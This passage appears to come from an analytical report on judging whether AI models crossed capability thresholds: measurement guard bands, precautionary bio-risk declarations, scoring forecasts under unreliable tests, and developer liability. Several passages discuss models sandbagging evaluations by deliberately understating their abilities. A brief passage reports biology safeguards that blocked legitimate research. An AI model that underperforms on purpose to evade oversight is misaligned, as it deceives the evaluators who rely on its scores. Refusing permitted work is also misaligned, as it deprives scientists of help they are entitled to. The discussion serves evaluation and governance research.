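Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's main interval starts at 1.5, so Greenblatt's range was probably too low. But one of METR's analyses gave 1.1, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3. If Greenblatt meant only the part of the speed-up caused by AI, his forecast should be compared with about 1.7 instead of 1.9.

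## How should a threshold be called when the measurement straddles it?

METR's 95% interval for the acceleration at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, with the threshold of 2 inside it. Traffic police and food inspectors face the same problem whenever a reading falls close to a legal limit, and measurement scientists have worked out rules for them. The standard guide is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106. (OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology, which drafts model regulations for measuring instruments.)

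The guide distinguishes two limits that AI companies' frameworks tend to merge. The tolerance limit applies to the true value, such as the actual concentration of mercury in a factory's wastewater, while the acceptance limit applies to the measured value. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band.

An inspector can accept an item that breaks the limit, which OIML calls the consumer's risk, or reject one that meets it, which is the producer's risk. For a capability threshold, the item is a model, and accepting it means treating it as below the threshold. Wrongly accepting a model therefore means missing a crossing, which puts the public at risk, while wrongly rejecting one means declaring a crossing that didn't happen, which burdens the developer and its customers.

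The simplest rule puts both limits in the same place. If the reading falls exactly on the limit, the decision then has a 50% chance of being wrong, whichever way it goes. Moving the acceptance limit reduces one risk and increases the other. Engineers who must show that a part meets its specification often move the limit inwards by two standard errors, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad part to at most 2.3%. Police move it outwards. If a radar gun has a standard error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, an officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only from

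100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h.

### A guard band on each side of 50%

An evaluator who wants to avoid both mistakes can put a guard band on each side of the threshold and give no firm verdict between them. To keep the chance of each mistake to about 5%, each band should be

guard band = 1.64 × standard error.

For a threshold at a 50% success rate, the standard error with 40 tasks is 7.9 points, as calculated earlier, so each band is 13 points wide and results from about 37% to 63% are undetermined. That means 14 or fewer successes count as below the threshold, 15 to 25 as undetermined, and 26 or more as above. With 400 tasks, each band shrinks to about 4 points, and the undetermined zone runs from about 46% to 54%.

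The table shows how often a test would end without a verdict.

| True success rate | Undetermined with 40 tasks | Undetermined with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 90% |
| 45% or 55% | 86% | 36% |
| 40% or 60% | 68% | about 1% |
| 30% or 70% | 19% | under 0.1% |

A 40-task test can show that a model is far from the threshold, but it is usually inconclusive for a model within 10 points. For example, Heron's cutoff was 24 break-ins out of 40, or 60%, and results from 19 to 29 were undetermined. The June result was 19 and the August result was 29, so neither would have justified a firm verdict.

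### Who has to prove what

Many decisions have only two options, such as whether a developer adds the safeguards. When the test doesn't settle whether a model crossed the threshold, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The next table applies three rules to the 40-task test with a 50% threshold.

| Rule | Counts as crossed from | A 45% model is wrongly called crossed | A 55% model is wrongly called below |
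|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the model is below | 15 successes | 87% | 1% |
| No guard band | 20 successes | 32% | 21% |
| Someone must show that the model is above | 26 successes | 1% | 87% |

OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. Suppose P is the probability that the model has crossed. Declaring a crossing has an expected cost of (1 − P) × the cost of a false crossing, and not declaring one has an expected cost of P × the cost of a missed crossing. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

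P > cost of a false crossing / (cost of a false crossing + cost of a missed crossing).

If missing a crossing is 19 times as bad as declaring one falsely, the developer should declare a crossing whenever P is above 5%. Heron failed a test that would have detected the ability 95% of the time, but its forecasters still put 11% on Heron having it. Under this rule, they should treat Heron as having crossed the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%.

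The burden of proof also determines who suffers from a poor test. Suppose someone must show that a model is above the 50% threshold, and the model's true success rate is 70%. A test with 40 tasks would show a crossing about 81% of the time. With only ten tasks, the model would need nine successes to keep the chance of a false crossing below 5%, which would happen only 15% of the time. A developer that would rather not find a crossing could therefore run a small test. If the developer must instead show that the model is below the threshold, a small test puts the developer at a disadvantage, because the result might be inconclusive even for a weak model. This is a good reason to put the burden on developers, who decide how much testing to pay for.

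### Errors that a guard band does not cover

OIML's method has two conditions that AI tests often fail to meet. The thing measured must be a single quantity with essentially one true value, and whoever measures it must already have corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. A guard band covers only the uncertainty that remains after those corrections.

Suppose a model scores 44% on 400 tasks with a basic scaffold. That is outside the undetermined zone, so the verdict is "below". If a better scaffold adds 11 points, as better tools did for Heron, the model scores 55% and the verdict is "above". The verdict changes even though both scores are precise and the guard band is the right width to account for chance.

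Testers can partly allow for weak elicitation by moving one edge of the zone. If they think more effort could raise a score by as much as 15 points, they should call a model "below" only when it scores under about 31% instead of 46%. The upper edge can stay where it is, because too little effort can only lower a score. The 15 points are hard to justify because the elicitation gap, unlike the standard error, doesn't come from a formula. Testers have to estimate it from experience with other models and a guess about untried tools.

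A guard band of any width fails against sandbagging, because a model that can choose its score could aim for 25% as easily as 44%. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may understate its abilities. Until such evaluations exist, a verdict of "below" should come with a separate estimate of the chance of sandbagging.

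An evaluator can put a guard band around a proxy score for a threshold defined in words, but not around the judgement that links the proxy to the threshold.

### Declarations made because nobody could rule out a crossing

The best-known early case is Claude Opus 4. Anthropic tested it on biological weapons with novices, experts and automated tasks, and could not rule out that it gave the kind of help described in the company's threshold at the time. Anthropic therefore released the model in May 2025 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. In an article reposted by Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained that the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested that synthesising something like COVID "might be possible" with its help.

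In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. The company said, though, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to hacking in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model. The declaration about Astra that August also began with an ability OpenAI could not rule out, but the company later decided that the model had reached the threshold.

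Google's framework includes early-warning tests with alert levels set below its thresholds. In August 2025, Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think knew enough about some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios to reach the alert level. That statement is more informative than "cannot rule out" because it places the model relative to a level Google had already set.

In all these cases, the developer put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. This is sensible when missing a crossing could help someone start a pandemic and wrongly declaring one means unnecessary refusals for some users.

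Once a developer has made such a declaration, it tends to repeat it for later models. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, and released Claude Sonnet 5.5 "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", with the same protections as Opus 5. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives a more definite conclusion for that model, describing CB-1 as likely crossed. It also notes that Anthropic now puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

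Anthropic found its own thresholds hard to use. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Learn Anthropic's copy of the company's explanation of its 2026 policy, refers to a "zone of ambiguity" in which there is no strong public case that the risk is high. Declaring a threshold crossed as a precaution is enough for a company deciding on its own safeguards, but it is much less persuasive to a competitor or government that the company wants to act too.

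### The threshold for novel weapons

By contrast, Anthropic judged during 2026 that Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 all fell short of CB-2, the higher threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It wrote that it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

The wording of the threshold changed in the same period. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of policy changes, the old version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires a model that can functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it could change whether a forecaster counts the threshold as crossed, because a model that saves an expert team months of work without replacing its best specialist fits the old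 description much better than the new one.

The automated tests could not show that a model had crossed the new version of the threshold, because Anthropic regards success on them as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability. Poor scores would have been a reason to rule out a crossing. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform in an unknown experiment and then design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 passed the first of two benchmarks, a mean score above the 75th percentile of the human participants. The second requires a mean above the best human's score. In the other test, the benchmark was to beat a specialised protein model at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble, and Mythos 5.1 did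 so.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, discussed earlier, also questions whether the RNA test drew out the model's full ability. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources given to the model, whose million tokens would have cost $50. The reviewers also found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders access for other risks.

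Another exercise matched the wording of CB-2 more closely because it tested whether generalists with the model could match specialists. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

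That result is only weak evidence that the model crossed the threshold. With five teams, two specialist teams would take the top two places by luck one time in ten, so even that outcome would not have shown that specialists were better. The task was also defensive, and planning is only part of what the threshold describes. Anthropic gave more weight to the weaknesses that experts found elsewhere, such as the model's tendency to converge on the same design however they prompted it.

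For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's experts worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 did.
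- No report from this or earlier exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The feasibility score is the best evidence that the model falls short, since a model whose plans experts consider unworkable does not replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also noted that the model often misjudged how novel an idea was. However, the teams did 15 days' work in two, assuming eight-hour working days, which suggests that the model is already very useful. They also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the scores may understate what it could do in a better set-up.

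Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never stated what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This is the most serious criticism of these judgements. The estimate of working days saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, and readers cannot tell whether 20 days, 50 days or any number at all would have changed the verdict. Under OIML's procedure, the parties establish a decision rule before anyone compares the measurement with the limit. Anthropic could have committed in advance to treating, say, a feasibility score of 6 as a presumptive crossing. It could still have argued that a particular 6 was misleading, but it would have had to do so in public.

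gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that gaps in the evidence create a structural bias towards "not crossed". Whether they do depends on the burden of proof. For CB-1, Anthropic had no decisive test and could not rule out a crossing, so it declared one. For CB-2, it offered positive evidence of the model's weakness rather than relying only on missing evidence. But a verdict that depends on a few experts finding enough weaknesses can be wrong if they fail to elicit the model's best performance.

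Anthropic officially placed Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, but in practice it treated them as something between the two levels. It added safeguards that weaker models such as Opus 5 did not have, restricting biology research that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

### What a precautionary declaration tells a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster predicted that a model would not cross a threshold, and the developer then announced that it could not rule out a crossing. Was the forecast wrong?

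The answer depends on how often the developer would have made the same announcement about a model that had not crossed. Take the 50% threshold and the test with 40 tasks again. The forecaster believes that the model's true success rate will be either 45% or 55%, and puts 30% on 55%, which would be a crossing. If the developer declares a crossing whenever it can't show that the model is below, it will declare one for 99% of the 55% models and 87% of the 45% models. By Bayes' rule,

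probability of a crossing after the declaration = (0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.87) ≈ 33%.

The declaration raises the forecaster's probability of a crossing from 30% to 33%. Had the developer declared a crossing only when the score was clearly above the threshold, the same announcement would have raised it to about 87%. A precautionary declaration is therefore weak evidence against a forecast of no crossing, even though it is sound safety practice.

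Declaring that a model crossed the threshold is much stronger evidence against a forecast that it would be nowhere near the threshold than against a forecast that it would fall slightly short. A model with a true success rate of 25% would reach the 15 successes needed for a declaration only about 5% of the time. The 2025 declaration for Claude Opus 4 is hard to reconcile with a forecast that such models would be useless to novices, but it easily fits a forecast that they would fall slightly short of significant help. The trial with 153 novices, which tested models from about the same time, doesn't rule that out.

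When a cautious developer doesn't declare a crossing, that is evidence too. If the developer in the example had made no declaration, the forecaster's probability should have fallen from 30% to about 3%. This works only if the developer applies its rule consistently. If it sometimes declares a crossing because it can't rule one out, and at other times waits for positive evidence, both its declarations and its silences are harder to interpret. Anthropic handles CB-1 and CB-2 differently, which has this effect, although the two thresholds may well deserve different rules.

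### The case for a third verdict

A developer could avoid much of this confusion by reporting one of three verdicts: below, above or undetermined. Both "above" and "undetermined" could still trigger safeguards automatically, but outsiders would know whether the developer had found good evidence of a crossing or had merely failed to rule one out.

OIML gives an example from food safety. Nandrolone is a steroid that farmers may not use to promote growth, but some animals produce it naturally, so regulators set a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory whose readings vary by 0.20 adds a guard band of 0.37, based on ten trial samples. If a sample reads 2.37 or more, it is suspect and the laboratory must run a confirmation test.

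Jackson and colleagues argue that AI thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is getting close. Google's alert levels serve this purpose, and gentic.news also recommends intermediate warning levels, so that weak evidence leads to more caution instead of less.

Anthropic has used a third verdict at least once. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and its targets were simulated people. That verdict fairly describes the evidence, but the case also shows how a developer could abuse a third verdict, since it can find a reason to doubt almost any test after seeing an unwelcome score.

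The main objection to a third verdict is that it could leave cases undecided indefinitely. More testing may not resolve a case close to the threshold, since a model exactly on it stays undetermined about 90% of the time even with 400 tasks. A developer with safeguards in place may also not want to resolve it, even though those safeguards can block its users' legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because so many had stopped legitimate work, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. It is hard to block help with weapons without also blocking some research of that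 kind.

A developer could also exploit the third verdict by retesting until it gets the answer it wants. A model exactly on the 50% threshold has a 4% chance of a "below" verdict in a single 40-task test. Over ten separate tests, the chance of at least one "below" verdict rises to 34%. The developer should therefore pool all the results and fix the maximum amount of testing in advance.

These problems are manageable if the third verdict has a default action and a deadline. Under Heron's framework, for instance, 18 or fewer break-ins out of 40 could count as below the threshold and 30 or more as above. For anything in between, the developer would apply the safeguards for a crossing and test Heron on new networks until it had results from 400. A pooled score under about 56% would then count as below and one over about 64% as above. Because either round could produce a wrong verdict by chance,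 a model exactly on the cutoff would be called "below" up to about 9% of the time, and a stricter developer could widen the in-between ranges. If the pooled score fell between 56% and 64%, the developer would keep the safeguards and record the outcome as undetermined.

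## How can a forecast be scored when nobody is sure what happened?

When the result is undetermined, Heron's developer should keep the safeguards on, but the forecasters' 70% still has to be scored. Even a clear result couldn't have proved them right or wrong, because someone who says 70% expects the event not to happen three times in ten.

A common shortcut counts a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. *Properization* (2018), a paper on how to construct scores, notes that this is the most popular measure for programs that sort cases into two classes, but that it has serious limitations. For example, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same mark.

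The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a better measure in 1950. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

Brier score = (p − y)².

Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if Heron crosses and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster's record is the average over many forecasts. If the event really has probability q, the average works out as

average Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

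Nobody can reduce the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by stating their real belief, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between p and y lacks this property. Scored that way, someone who believes 70% would average 0.42 by reporting 70% and a better 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

### When the verdict is unreliable

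The formula needs a value for y, and a capability test supplies only a verdict that may be wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for a grader that makes mistakes. Let a be the false-crossing rate among models that have not crossed, b the missed-crossing rate among models that have, and q the probability of a true crossing. Then

rate of reported crossings = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − a − b)q.

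Suppose forecasters give each of 100 models like Heron a 70% chance of crossing the threshold, and 70 of them do cross. The test has a false-crossing rate of 5% and a missed-crossing rate of 40%. On average, it reports 42 of the 70 true crossings and adds 1.5 false ones, so the reported crossing rate is 43.5%.

The forecasters were exactly right about the models, but they look overconfident. A critic who checked 20 of the forecasts would typically find about nine reported crossings. If the verdicts were reliable, accurate 70% forecasts would lead to so few crossings less than 2% of the time, so the critic would seem to have good evidence of bias.

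The Brier score makes the same mistake.

| Stated probability | Average score against the truth | Average score against the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.316 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 43.5% | 0.280 | 0.246 |

When scored against the reports, the accurate forecaster does worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. The best strategy is to say 43.5%, which predicts the test results well but is a poor forecast of what the models can do.

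A report of no crossing is especially misleading. With these error rates, there is still about a 50% chance that the threshold was crossed, as there was when Heron failed its test, and scoring the forecast as if the answer were a definite no ignores that chance.

### Correcting the outcome

If we know a and b, we can undo the error on average by applying the correction for a faulty grader to each report. Write the report as 1 for a crossing and 0 for none. The reports average 1 − b for models that have crossed and a for the others, so subtracting a and dividing by the difference gives

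corrected outcome = (report − a) / (1 − a − b).

This averages 1 for models that have crossed and 0 for models that have not. In the example, a reported crossing becomes 1.73 and a report of no crossing becomes −0.09. Neither number is a possible outcome for a real model, but over the 100 models they average 0.70, the true rate.

To correct the Brier score, we first rewrite it as p² + (1 − 2p)y, which works because y is always 0 or 1 and so y² equals y. Replacing y with the corrected outcome then gives the 70% forecast a score of −0.20 after a reported crossing and 0.53 after a report of no crossing. The average score is 0.21, the same as if we had known the truth every time.

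The correction makes scores much noisier. In this example, comparing two forecasters with the same precision takes almost four times as many forecasts as it would with reliable verdicts. This is a serious problem because a developer may test only a handful of models a year.

The larger problem is that evaluators rarely know b, the share of crossings that the test misses. If they believed b was 20% when it was really 40%, the corrected rate would be 51% and the forecasters would still look overconfident. If they believed it was 50%, the corrected rate would be 86% and the forecasters would look underconfident. Collecting more forecasts doesn't help, because the error is in the correction. To know b, the evaluators would have to know how much ability their elicitation fails to bring out and how often models sandbag.

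The correction also fails if the error rates depend on the forecast, which they easily could. Suppose a developer pays for a thorough test, which misses 10% of crossings, only when its forecasters give more than 50%. Otherwise it runs a cheap test that misses 60%. Two such developers build equally capable models, 70% of which cross the threshold. The first developer's forecasters always say 70%, and its tests report crossings 64.5% of the time. The second developer's forecasters always say 30%, and its tests report crossings 29.5% of the time. The second group's forecasts are 40 points too low, but they look almost perfect because they led the developer to use a test that misses most crossings.

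Each developer's error rate has to come from the test that developer ran, so using a single rate for both would not fix this. The people whose forecasts will be scored should not choose the test.

### Imperfect observations in weather and finance

Meteorologists face a more tractable version of this problem. They check forecasts against thermometer readings, radar data and reconstructions of past weather, all of which contain errors. In 2017 the statistician Christopher Ferro set out a general condition for a score that corrects for such errors. For any given truth, the corrected score's average over the possible observation errors must equal the ordinary score against that truth. The corrected Brier score above meets this condition.

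Observation errors also affect forecasts of a quantity. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees around the forecast, and the thermometer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The readings have a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees (√(2² + 1.5²)), so an ordinary proper score gives the best average score to a forecaster who states 2.5, although the correct figure for the temperature is 2. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) gives Ferro's correction for this case, which subtracts the variance of the instrument's error from the squared distance between forecast and reading. With this correction, the forecaster who states 2 degrees gets the best average score.

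They also propose a different correction. The scorer works out how likely each possible truth is given the reading, then averages the ordinary score over those possibilities, rather than adjusting the reading itself. The resulting score has the same average as Ferro's, and its variance is never larger.

In Heron's case, the chance that the threshold was truly crossed is 97% if a crossing is reported and about 50% if none is. The 70% forecast would score 0.10 in the first case and 0.29 in the second, which again averages 0.21. These scores are much more sensible than −0.20 and 0.53.

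But to calculate them, the scorer has to supply a starting probability, set before seeing the test result, that the model had crossed the threshold. Meteorologists can take this from long records of past temperatures. For a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, the starting probability is itself a forecast. If the scorer starts from 30%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would get the best expected score by reporting about 45%, so the rule rewards forecasters for moving towards the scorer's opinion.

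When two records of what happened disagree and nobody knows which is better, forecasts can be scored against both. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a study of record-breaking heat, used two weather datasets: ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and HRES-fc0, taken from the starting conditions of a high-resolution forecasting model. The researchers thought HRES-fc0 was probably closer to the truth, but they also calculated corrected scores both ways, scoring forecasts against each dataset while treating the other as the truth. An evaluator with two hacking tests that disagree could do the same. If the same forecaster scores better both ways, the evaluator can choose between the forecasters without deciding which test is better.

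Economists who forecast volatility, which is how much a price tends to move, never observe the true value. They usually substitute the square of the day's price change, which equals the true variance on average but may be far off on any one day. In 2011 Andrew Patton showed that only some scores still rank forecasters correctly with such a substitute.

Squared error still ranks forecasters correctly when a noisy substitute replaces the true outcome, because the noise adds the same amount to everyone's average score. Absolute error can rank them wrongly because it rewards forecasting the median. For example, when the squared price change is used as a substitute for the variance and price changes follow a bell curve, the median squared change is only about 45% of the variance. A forecaster who always stated about 45% of the true variance would beat one who got it right.

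Squared error preserves the ranking of forecasts only if the substitute for the true outcome is right on average. A capability test that misses 40% of crossings and reports a crossing in 5% of cases where none occurred doesn't meet this condition, so the uncorrected Brier score was better for a forecast of 43.5% than for one of 70%. Weather and finance offer good methods for handling noise, but the errors in capability tests are mostly in one direction, and nobody has measured their size.

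### Leaving out the unclear cases

Forecasting platforms often don't score a question when nobody can establish what happened. Metaculus, one of the largest, resolves such a question as ambiguous, and annuls a question that was faulty. Neither kind affects forecasters' scores.

This is fair when the reason has nothing to do with the answer, for instance if Heron's developer cancels the model before training. It is unfair if one answer is harder to establish than the other. Let c₁ be the share of true crossings that get a clear verdict, and c₀ the share of non-crossings that do. Among the questions that count,

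share of crossings = q × c₁ / (q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₀).

If 70% of models cross the threshold, but only half of the crossings get a clear verdict while 90% of the non-crossings do, crossings make up 56% of the scored questions. A forecaster who gave each model a 70% chance again looks overconfident. In the extreme case, a platform accepts every reported crossing and annuls every report of no crossing because the test is too weak to rule a crossing out. Every scored question then resolves yes, so the best strategy is to forecast 100% every time.

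Forecasters who understand the rule can adjust by forecasting the chance of a crossing given that the question counts. That makes their scores fair again, but a developer deciding whether to train Heron needs to know the chance of any crossing, including one that nobody can prove afterwards.

Even if c₁ and c₀ are equal, annulment removes the close cases, where good judgement matters most. Suppose two forecasters do equally well on models far from the threshold. On close ones, each picks the correct side 60% of the time, but one states 60% confidence and the other 95%. Their average Brier scores on those cases would be 0.24 and 0.36, a large difference that would not count if the platform annulled them all.

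### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up.

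Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The February measurement implies about a one in five chance that Opus 4.6 had already passed 24 hours, if the upper half of its 95% interval is treated as part of a bell curve on a log scale. But Cotra's argument was about where ten more months of progress would lead, so the table extends the February figures at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and at the faster recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

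| Horizon in February | After ten months at the long-run pace | At the faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (lower end) | 16 hours | 36 hours |
| 12 hours (estimate) | 35 hours | 82 hours |
| 66 hours (upper end) | 194 hours | 453 hours |

Even at the slower pace, the probability of ending the year above 24 hours had risen from 50% to about 82%, so Cotra had good reason to raise her median. The evidence for more than 100 hours was weaker, because exceeding that level would require either a February horizon well above the estimate or growth faster than both of these rates. Her original median of 24 hours also remained possible, since the largest cut that METR got from alternative curves in March, 35%, would lower the long-run projection to 23 hours.

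In the subtitle of her March post, Cotra notes that she was revisiting the prediction ten months early. Early scoring is biased toward finding underestimates. The longest horizon achieved so far can only rise, so before the year ends a forecast can be shown to be too low but not too high. If people revisit forecasts mainly when a new model surprises them, they will find many underestimates.

The later data suggest a smaller miss than Cotra expected in March. METR's old suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so its results could not have distinguished a horizon of 24 hours from one of 100. Faisal reports a working week for GPT-6 Astra on the suite that Kinniment and colleagues extended in November. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range. Six more weeks at the recent pace would bring the best horizon to about 52 hours by 31 December. If Cotra's forecast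 followed a bell curve on a log scale, it gave about a 10% chance to anything above 52 hours.

A result like that would mean the January forecast was somewhat low, but by an ordinary amount. A result of more than 100 hours would count much more against that forecast, because the same curve gave it only about a 1% chance. The January median of 24 hours is also closer to the November figure than the March guess of over 100 hours is, whether the gap is measured in hours or in doublings.

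That comparison may be unfair to the March guess. The January forecast extended METR's published trend, so it reads naturally as a forecast of METR's measurement. In March, Cotra was guessing what the horizon would be "if we could measure this". The new suite may give lower or higher figures than the old one would have. If its human times shared an error as large as the 2.3-fold one ErnestScribbler considered, a measured 40 hours could correspond to a true horizon of 17 hours, which would make the January forecast look good, or 92 hours, which would make the March guess look nearly right.

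### Measured value, true value or a distribution

Scoring Cotra's forecast requires a rule that covers a range of outcomes. A simple one treats it as three yes-or-no forecasts: an 80% chance that the time horizon is more than 15 hours, a 50% chance that it is more than 24 and a 20% chance that it is more than 40. The average Brier score is 0.11 if the horizon falls between 15 and 40 hours and 0.31 if it falls outside that range. If Cotra's probabilities were right, her expected score would be 0.19.

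A reading of 39 hours would therefore score 0.11 and one of 41 hours 0.31, although no test can distinguish the two. Weather centres use a rule called the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. This removes the sudden jump but still treats the reading as exact.

Anyone can look up **the measured value**, provided the forecast names the version of the test, but the value also depends on choices unrelated to ability. METR says its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. It had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it listed the gaps. A measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks, so a model released in late December could have the longest horizon in the world and not appear on the chart until January. When METR changed suites in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had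 measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A forecast that names an old suite may therefore become impossible to score.

Noise in the measurement also makes a good forecaster look overconfident. If Cotra's probabilities were right, the true horizon would fall outside her 15-to-40-hour range 40% of the time. With a measurement as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6, the measured horizon would fall outside that range about 57% of the time.

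Scoring against **the true value** avoids these accidents, but someone has to define that value. Nguyen and Fithian define a model's true horizon relative to a particular pool of tasks, so each pool has its own true horizon. The choice of pool can matter more than any error in the test. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's central estimate of the 80% horizon for its own internal research work comes to about 12 minutes, while a conversion to METR's scale gives 26.7 hours for the leading models. Cotra's forecast was about METR's kind of software task, so the 12-minute figure doesn't count against it, though it would count heavily against a prediction, based on that forecast, of how much of a researcher's job AI could do.

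**A distribution over outcomes** is the most honest description of what people know. METR's March review found that the mix of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Suppose a panel therefore estimates the true horizon at 40 hours, with a 95% range from 20 to 80. Averaging the score over that range gives Cotra's forecast 0.21, close to the 0.19 she should have expected. This seems the fairest score on the evidence available in early December, and it doesn't depend on which side of 40 hours the reading falls.

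For a yes-or-no question, if the panel believes there is a probability m that the model crossed, then

average score = (p − m)² + m(1 − m).

Only the first term differs between forecasters, so the one whose forecast is closest to the panel's probability scores best. At m = 50%, forecasts of 70% and 30% both score 0.29. Anthropic's research threshold is close to this case. The calculations from METR's assessment put the chance that progress had doubled at about 40 to 50%, which is at most a slight reason to prefer a forecaster who had said 30% to one who had said 70%. Reading the forecasts first might pull the panel towards them, so it should settle on its probability without seeing them.

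The best practical choice is probably to score threshold forecasts against the measured result and have forecasters state how reliable they think the test is. Heron's forecasters could have given three numbers: a 70% chance that the model has the ability, a 60% chance that the test shows the ability if the model has it, and a 5% chance that the test reports the ability if the model lacks it. Together these imply a 43.5% chance of a reported crossing. If the test then reported no crossing, that forecast would score 0.19, whereas a forecast of 70% would score 0.49. The developer could still use the 70% for planning.

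Forecasters could exploit this by blaming the test whenever they expect to be wrong about the model. To check such claims, researchers can run the same test on models in which they have hidden abilities themselves, as in the password experiments, and count how many of those abilities the test detects. That gives a rough value for b, though only for abilities hidden in that way. Forecasters can also predict results on individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian compared statistical models by how well they predicted held-back attempts. With so many attempts, each recorded as a success or a failure, proper scoring rules could separate even quite similar statistical models. A version of METR's curve that gave every AI model the same slope beat the original on 11 of 12 measures. A developer could score its forecasters on such predictions within days of a test, without waiting for agreement on whether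 the model had crossed the threshold.

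## What could a law hold a developer to when the outcome stays uncertain?

Lawmakers have to decide exactly what to penalise, because a developer that breaks a law can lose money or permission to sell its model, while a forecaster with a poor score loses only some credibility. Under **outcome liability**, a developer pays if it said a model would not cross a threshold and the model did. Under **forecast liability**, it pays if the forecast was dishonest or careless at the time, whatever happened later. Under a **procedural duty**, it only has to follow set steps for forecasting, testing and reporting. California and the European Union rely mostly on procedural duties.

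### Outcome liability

Suppose that in January Heron's developer assures a regulator that the model will not cross the threshold, although its own forecasters put the chance of a crossing at 70%. Under outcome liability, the regulator wins if it proves that the model actually crossed it, whatever the developer believed.

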